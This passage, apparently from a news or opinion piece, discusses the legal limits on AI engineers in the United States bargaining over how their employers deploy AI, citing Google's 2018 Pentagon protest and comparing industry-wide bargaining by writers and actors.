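Engineers who want a say over how companies deploy AI face a legal limit, because American employers generally have no duty to bargain over which products they sell or to whom. In the United States, that would exclude the DeepMind staff's concern about military customers. Engineers can still press such demands by acting together, as Google's employees did in 2018, when their protests led the company to let a Pentagon contract on drone footage lapse. The opinion article in IPS Journal argues that engineers who build AI have unusual power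 because they are expensive to train and hard to replace. That power may not last, and people who are hard to replace can also get a great deal by negotiating alone.

Some of the organisers wanted to copy the writers and actors, who bargain with a whole industry. The writers' health fund collects contributions from every studio that hires them. A dismissed Swedish accountant can turn to her council even if her old employer goes bankrupt. American engineers have so far won contracts one company at a time, and an engineer who changes employer loses those terms.
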